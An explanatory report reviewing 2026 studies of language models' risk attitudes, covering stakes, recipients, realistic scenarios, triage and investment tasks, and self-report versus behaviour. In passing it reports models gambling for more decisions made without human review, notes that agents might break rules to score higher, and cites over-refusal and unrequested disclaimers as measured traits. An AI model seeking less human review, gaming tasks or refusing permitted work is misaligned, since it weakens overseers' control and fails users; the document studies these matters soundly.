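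Older models often calculated the expected value correctly but then gave more weight to the details of the scenario. Newer models tended to ignore the scenario. Among choices that followed expected value, the share made without discussing the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This looks more like a change in disposition than in ability, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal what produced its choice.

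A model can also be stable without being risk-neutral. In scenarios where a low outcome had a drastic stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, the models chose cautiously, and rewording moved their switching point by at most 6% of the range of offers. In scenarios where a low outcome only meant less of something, such as revenue, rewording moved it by 15 to 24%. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model gives stable answers whenever the situation points to one clear rule, whether or not that rule is to maximize expected value.

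The trend towards neutrality is not universal. On plain gambles over money, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-5.2 were more risk-averse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 is the clearest counterexample among the leading models, since it was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context than the others. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that on tasks about preferences, answers become more human-like as models become larger or more advanced. People are usually risk-averse, so this finding seems to conflict with the trend towards neutrality, though it covers more preferences than risk attitude.

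### From 10 dollars to 10 million

To test the effect of stakes, Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with average payoffs from 10 dollars to 10 million. Each had an even chance of paying half the average or one and a half times the average. The table gives the risk premium as a share of the average payoff:

| Model | Premium at 10 dollars | Premium at 10 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Close to 0% | Less than 4% either way |
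| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

The largest gamble paid either 5 million or 15 million dollars, and Sonnet 5 valued it at about 7.6 million. Every prompt included the expected value, so the model's growing caution cannot be due to failing to calculate it.

A fixed CARA coefficient does not explain this pattern either. An agent with a 5% premium on the 10-dollar gamble has a coefficient of about 0.04, which would give it a 48% premium on a gamble that pays 500 or 1,500 dollars. Opus 5 and Gemini had premiums of only about 15% even at 10 million dollars. Their caution grew with the stakes, but far more slowly than a fixed coefficient predicts, so a coefficient measured on small gambles would greatly overstate their caution on large ones.

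It is unclear why the models become more cautious as stakes rise. They may have learned it from text about people, who tend to do the same, or from alignment training. Either way, someone who tried Sonnet 5 with a small investment and then gave it a large one would find it more cautious than the trial suggested.

The two models that seemed risk-neutral at every stake were not neutral under a different prompt. In a separate set of plain gambles, Llama 4 Maverick valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $123. Qwen3 8B took the sure amount in double-or-nothing gambles even at the lowest offer. The researchers treated choices like Qwen's as a failure to do the task rather than a preference, because almost no attitude to risk would justify them.

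### Choosing for someone else

In another version of the token game, the model chose for itself, for a person or for another AI. When it chose for someone else, the prompt asked it to estimate what that person or AI would prefer. Five of the nine models changed their choices:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
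| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

All five were most cautious for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B stayed close to 9.5 throughout.

This difference does not necessarily mean a model's own risk attitude changed. A model that correctly believes most people dislike risk should choose more cautiously for a person, even if it is risk-neutral itself. The four models that made no distinction may be easier to predict but may serve a cautious user less well.

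The researchers then told the models what the tokens would determine. For an AI, more tokens meant either more computing power or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour, and for a person each token meant 10 dollars. Twenty of the 42 usable comparisons showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards caution. When Opus 5 played for itself, its certainty equivalent fell by 0.51 tokens with computing power at stake and by 1.06 with steering. GPT-5.6 Sol did not change at all. No model received anything, so these results show only how models respond to a described consequence.

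### Pensions and autonomy

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, on subjects such as medicine, crops, public transport and an AI's own resources. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most of them, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six.

In one scenario, the model managed a teachers' pension fund and chose between a fixed annual return and a gamble with an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year for ten years. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which were nearly risk-neutral elsewhere, became strongly risk-averse here. In one reply, Opus 5 calculated that a sure 6% would multiply the fund by 1.79, while the gamble would multiply it by 2.16 on average. It still chose the sure return because a shortfall would hurt retirees more than a surplus would help them. An examiner who scored this answer by average return would mark it wrong, even though the calculation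 was correct.

Another scenario concerned how many of its decisions an AI should make without human review. The gamble gave an even chance of 80 or 10 unreviewed decisions in every 100. Opus 5 turned it down for a sure 14, writing that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. When the sure number was 34, Gemini and GPT-5.6 took the gamble because its average was 45. If Opus 5 sees no benefit in having more autonomy, its choice reveals little about its attitude to risk.

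The researchers pooled eight versions of the token game with these scenarios and found no model that was clearly risk-averse in some settings and clearly risk-seeking in others. Whether a model sought or avoided risk was therefore more consistent across settings than how strongly it did so. However, all the gambles had even odds, so the results may not apply to rare disasters or long shots.

Setting also affects choices that involve no gamble. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models split money equally in sharing games, but maximized their own payoff more when the prompt hid the social context.

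### Separating perceived danger from action

In most real decisions nobody states the odds, so a model that acts boldly may like risk or may have failed to notice it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to separate these explanations by recording how dangerous each model thought a situation was as well as what it did. They tested six models and 100 people on three tasks:

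- In drone navigation, the player guided a drone past walls in an unseen wind and then rated the danger from 0 to 100. The more it moved up and down rather than forwards while the wind was blowing, the more cautious its score.
- In clinical triage, the player watched a simulated patient's vital signs, rated the patient's risk and assigned one of five levels of urgency.
- In investment, the player studied recent prices, rated the market's risk and divided money among three assets of low, medium and high volatility.

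Two models can agree about a danger but act on it differently. For example, both might rate a patient's risk at 60 out of 100, but one assigns the second most urgent level and the other the third. The researchers put all decisions on a scale from 1 (cautious) to 5 (aggressive) and fitted a curve predicting each model's decision from its danger rating. They defined the model's risk attitude as the curve's average height across all ratings from 0 to 100, and used the slope to measure how strongly the model responded to rising danger.

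This table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6):

| Model | Rank in both clinical triage and investment | Rank in drone navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 |

Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive drone pilot but the most cautious in the other two tasks. Sun and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 1.00 for the three rankings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), but only after leaving out Grok 4. With all six models, W is about 0.62, which is not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

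The order of the other five is still unlikely to be luck. If the rankings were random, the chance of five models coming in the same order in all three tasks would be 1 in 14,400. If any one of six models could be dropped to get a match, the chance would rise to at most 1 in 2,400.

Six models are weak evidence of how common such consistency is. With one exception among them, the true share of models that fail to keep their place could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 64%, even if the six were a random sample, which they were not. The exception, Grok 4, was also the least consistent within tasks. In triage, when it gave similar danger ratings, it made its most common decision only 66% of the time, compared with at least 91% for the others.

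The drone task may also have measured skill. A player may move up and down because it is being careful or because it is bad at finding a way round the walls, and the danger rating does not distinguish the two. This might partly explain Grok 4's reversal, though nobody has tested it.

The models' ranking by slope differed across tasks. A model that was cautious overall in two tasks might react sharply to growing danger in one and only slightly in the other.

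The people's risk attitudes covered a much wider range than the models', a difference Sun and colleagues attribute to alignment training. Some of the difference comes from sample size. If both groups came from the same bell-shaped distribution, a sample of 100 would typically span about twice the range of a sample of six.

Sun and colleagues also conclude that risk attitude and capability are independent, because models with comparable benchmark results had different attitudes. They report no benchmark results for the six models, so their data do not test that claim.

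### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Sun and colleagues call risk attitude a stable property of most models, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that it often depended on the stakes, recipient or setting. The two groups tested different models and also measured stability differently. Sun and colleagues tested whether the more cautious of two models in one task was also the more cautious in another, while Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether a single model's risk premium stayed the same across conditions.

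A model's caution can change with the stakes while its rank among other models stays the same. In the dollar gambles, the four frontier models had the same order of caution at 10 dollars and at 10 million, with GPT-5.6 Sol the least cautious and Sonnet 5 the most. But Sonnet 5's premium, which was 10% at 10 dollars, changed by 14 percentage points at 10 million.

This evidence is not conclusive, because the models' ranking by caution also changed in some settings. Sonnet 5 was more cautious than Opus 5 with dollars, but Opus 5 was much more cautious when choosing tokens for a person (7.98, compared with 9.48 for Sonnet 5).

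A hospital that found one model more cautious than another at triage could use Sun and colleagues' result to guess that the same model would also be more cautious when investing. The result would not show whether either model was cautious enough. Mikaelson and colleagues' profiles give a better idea of how cautious a model is. A user can expect GPT-5.6 Sol to follow expected value in most small gambles, but would need to test Opus 5 in the intended setting and at the intended stakes.

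### Risk aversion in one-word answers

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the attitude a model shows when it has no room to reason. Twelve models chose between two investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies), and had to answer with a single letter. For the open models, the researchers read the scores for each letter directly. For the others, they mostly repeated the question and counted the answers. They then fitted the formula

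value = r − β(s² + r²)

where r is the expected return in percent, s is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral. Suppose one investment returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30. The formula gives values of 4.6 and 6.9 for Qwen, which should choose the second investment, and 3.6 and −1.4 for Ministral, which should choose the first.

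When one investment had a higher return and lower risk, all twelve models favoured it. Their differences in β therefore probably reflect preference rather than a failure to understand the numbers.

The models did less well on other checks. When the two investments were identical, nine of the twelve models put an average of more than 95% of their probability on one letter. The researchers corrected for this by asking every question in both orders. Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two.

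Larger models were not always less risk-averse. Llama 3.1 70B was less risk-averse than the 8B version, but GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new questions of the same kind, the measured values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The match is close, but it shows control only over one-letter investment choices. The researchers checked how coherent those choices were, but not the model's general ability or its other traits.

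### What models say about their traits

A questionnaire would be an easier way to learn a model's dispositions, if the model's answers matched its behaviour. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 statements about habits specific to language models, such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered the questionnaire 30 times, and the answers grouped into five reliable traits. Then 151 people and several language models rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour.

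The human ratings correlated on average at 0.51 with the language models' ratings, but at only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. The main exception was verbosity, where self-descriptions correlated with human ratings at 0.40. A model's answers about its character can therefore be very consistent but almost useless for predicting its behaviour.

For one trait, responsiveness, the self-descriptions matched the language-model ratings much better (0.53) than the human ratings (0.18). This is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which one model rates another's personality, because the two models may share ideas about character that people would not recognize in the behaviour.

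*The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that models' self-reported personality traits did not consistently predict their behaviour in five tasks. Some of the Qwen models trained to be risk-averse showed the same mismatch. They described themselves as cautious but kept gambling.

The token game falls between a questionnaire and real behaviour, because the model makes a choice but nothing happens as a result. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that their profiles may not predict whether a model takes risks as an agent, for example by breaking rules to score higher on a task.

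### Why a correlation would not settle the question

GPT-5.6 is more able and more risk-neutral than GPT-4, but OpenAI also changed much else between them, including the training data and methods. If later models trained on many more maths problems with checkable answers, for example, that could make them better at exams and also more inclined to treat every choice as an arithmetic problem. Ability and risk neutrality would then rise together, although a developer might still be able to change one without the other.

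Comparisons of risk attitude between companies' models have the same limit as comparisons of guessing rates, because the models also differ in other ways. Even Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which come from the same company and generation, differ in more than risk attitude. Opus 5 shows that a very capable model can be risk-averse, but not that Anthropic could make it risk-neutral without affecting its ability.

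A lack of correlation would be just as hard to interpret. For instance, training for caution might lower ability, but a company that trains its models to be cautious might also use more computing power, which would hide the loss.

A better test would start with one model, change only its risk attitude, and compare its ability scores before and after. Outside researchers cannot freely retrain GPT-5.6 or Opus 5, but they could instruct each model to adopt several risk attitudes and give it the same ability tests under each instruction.
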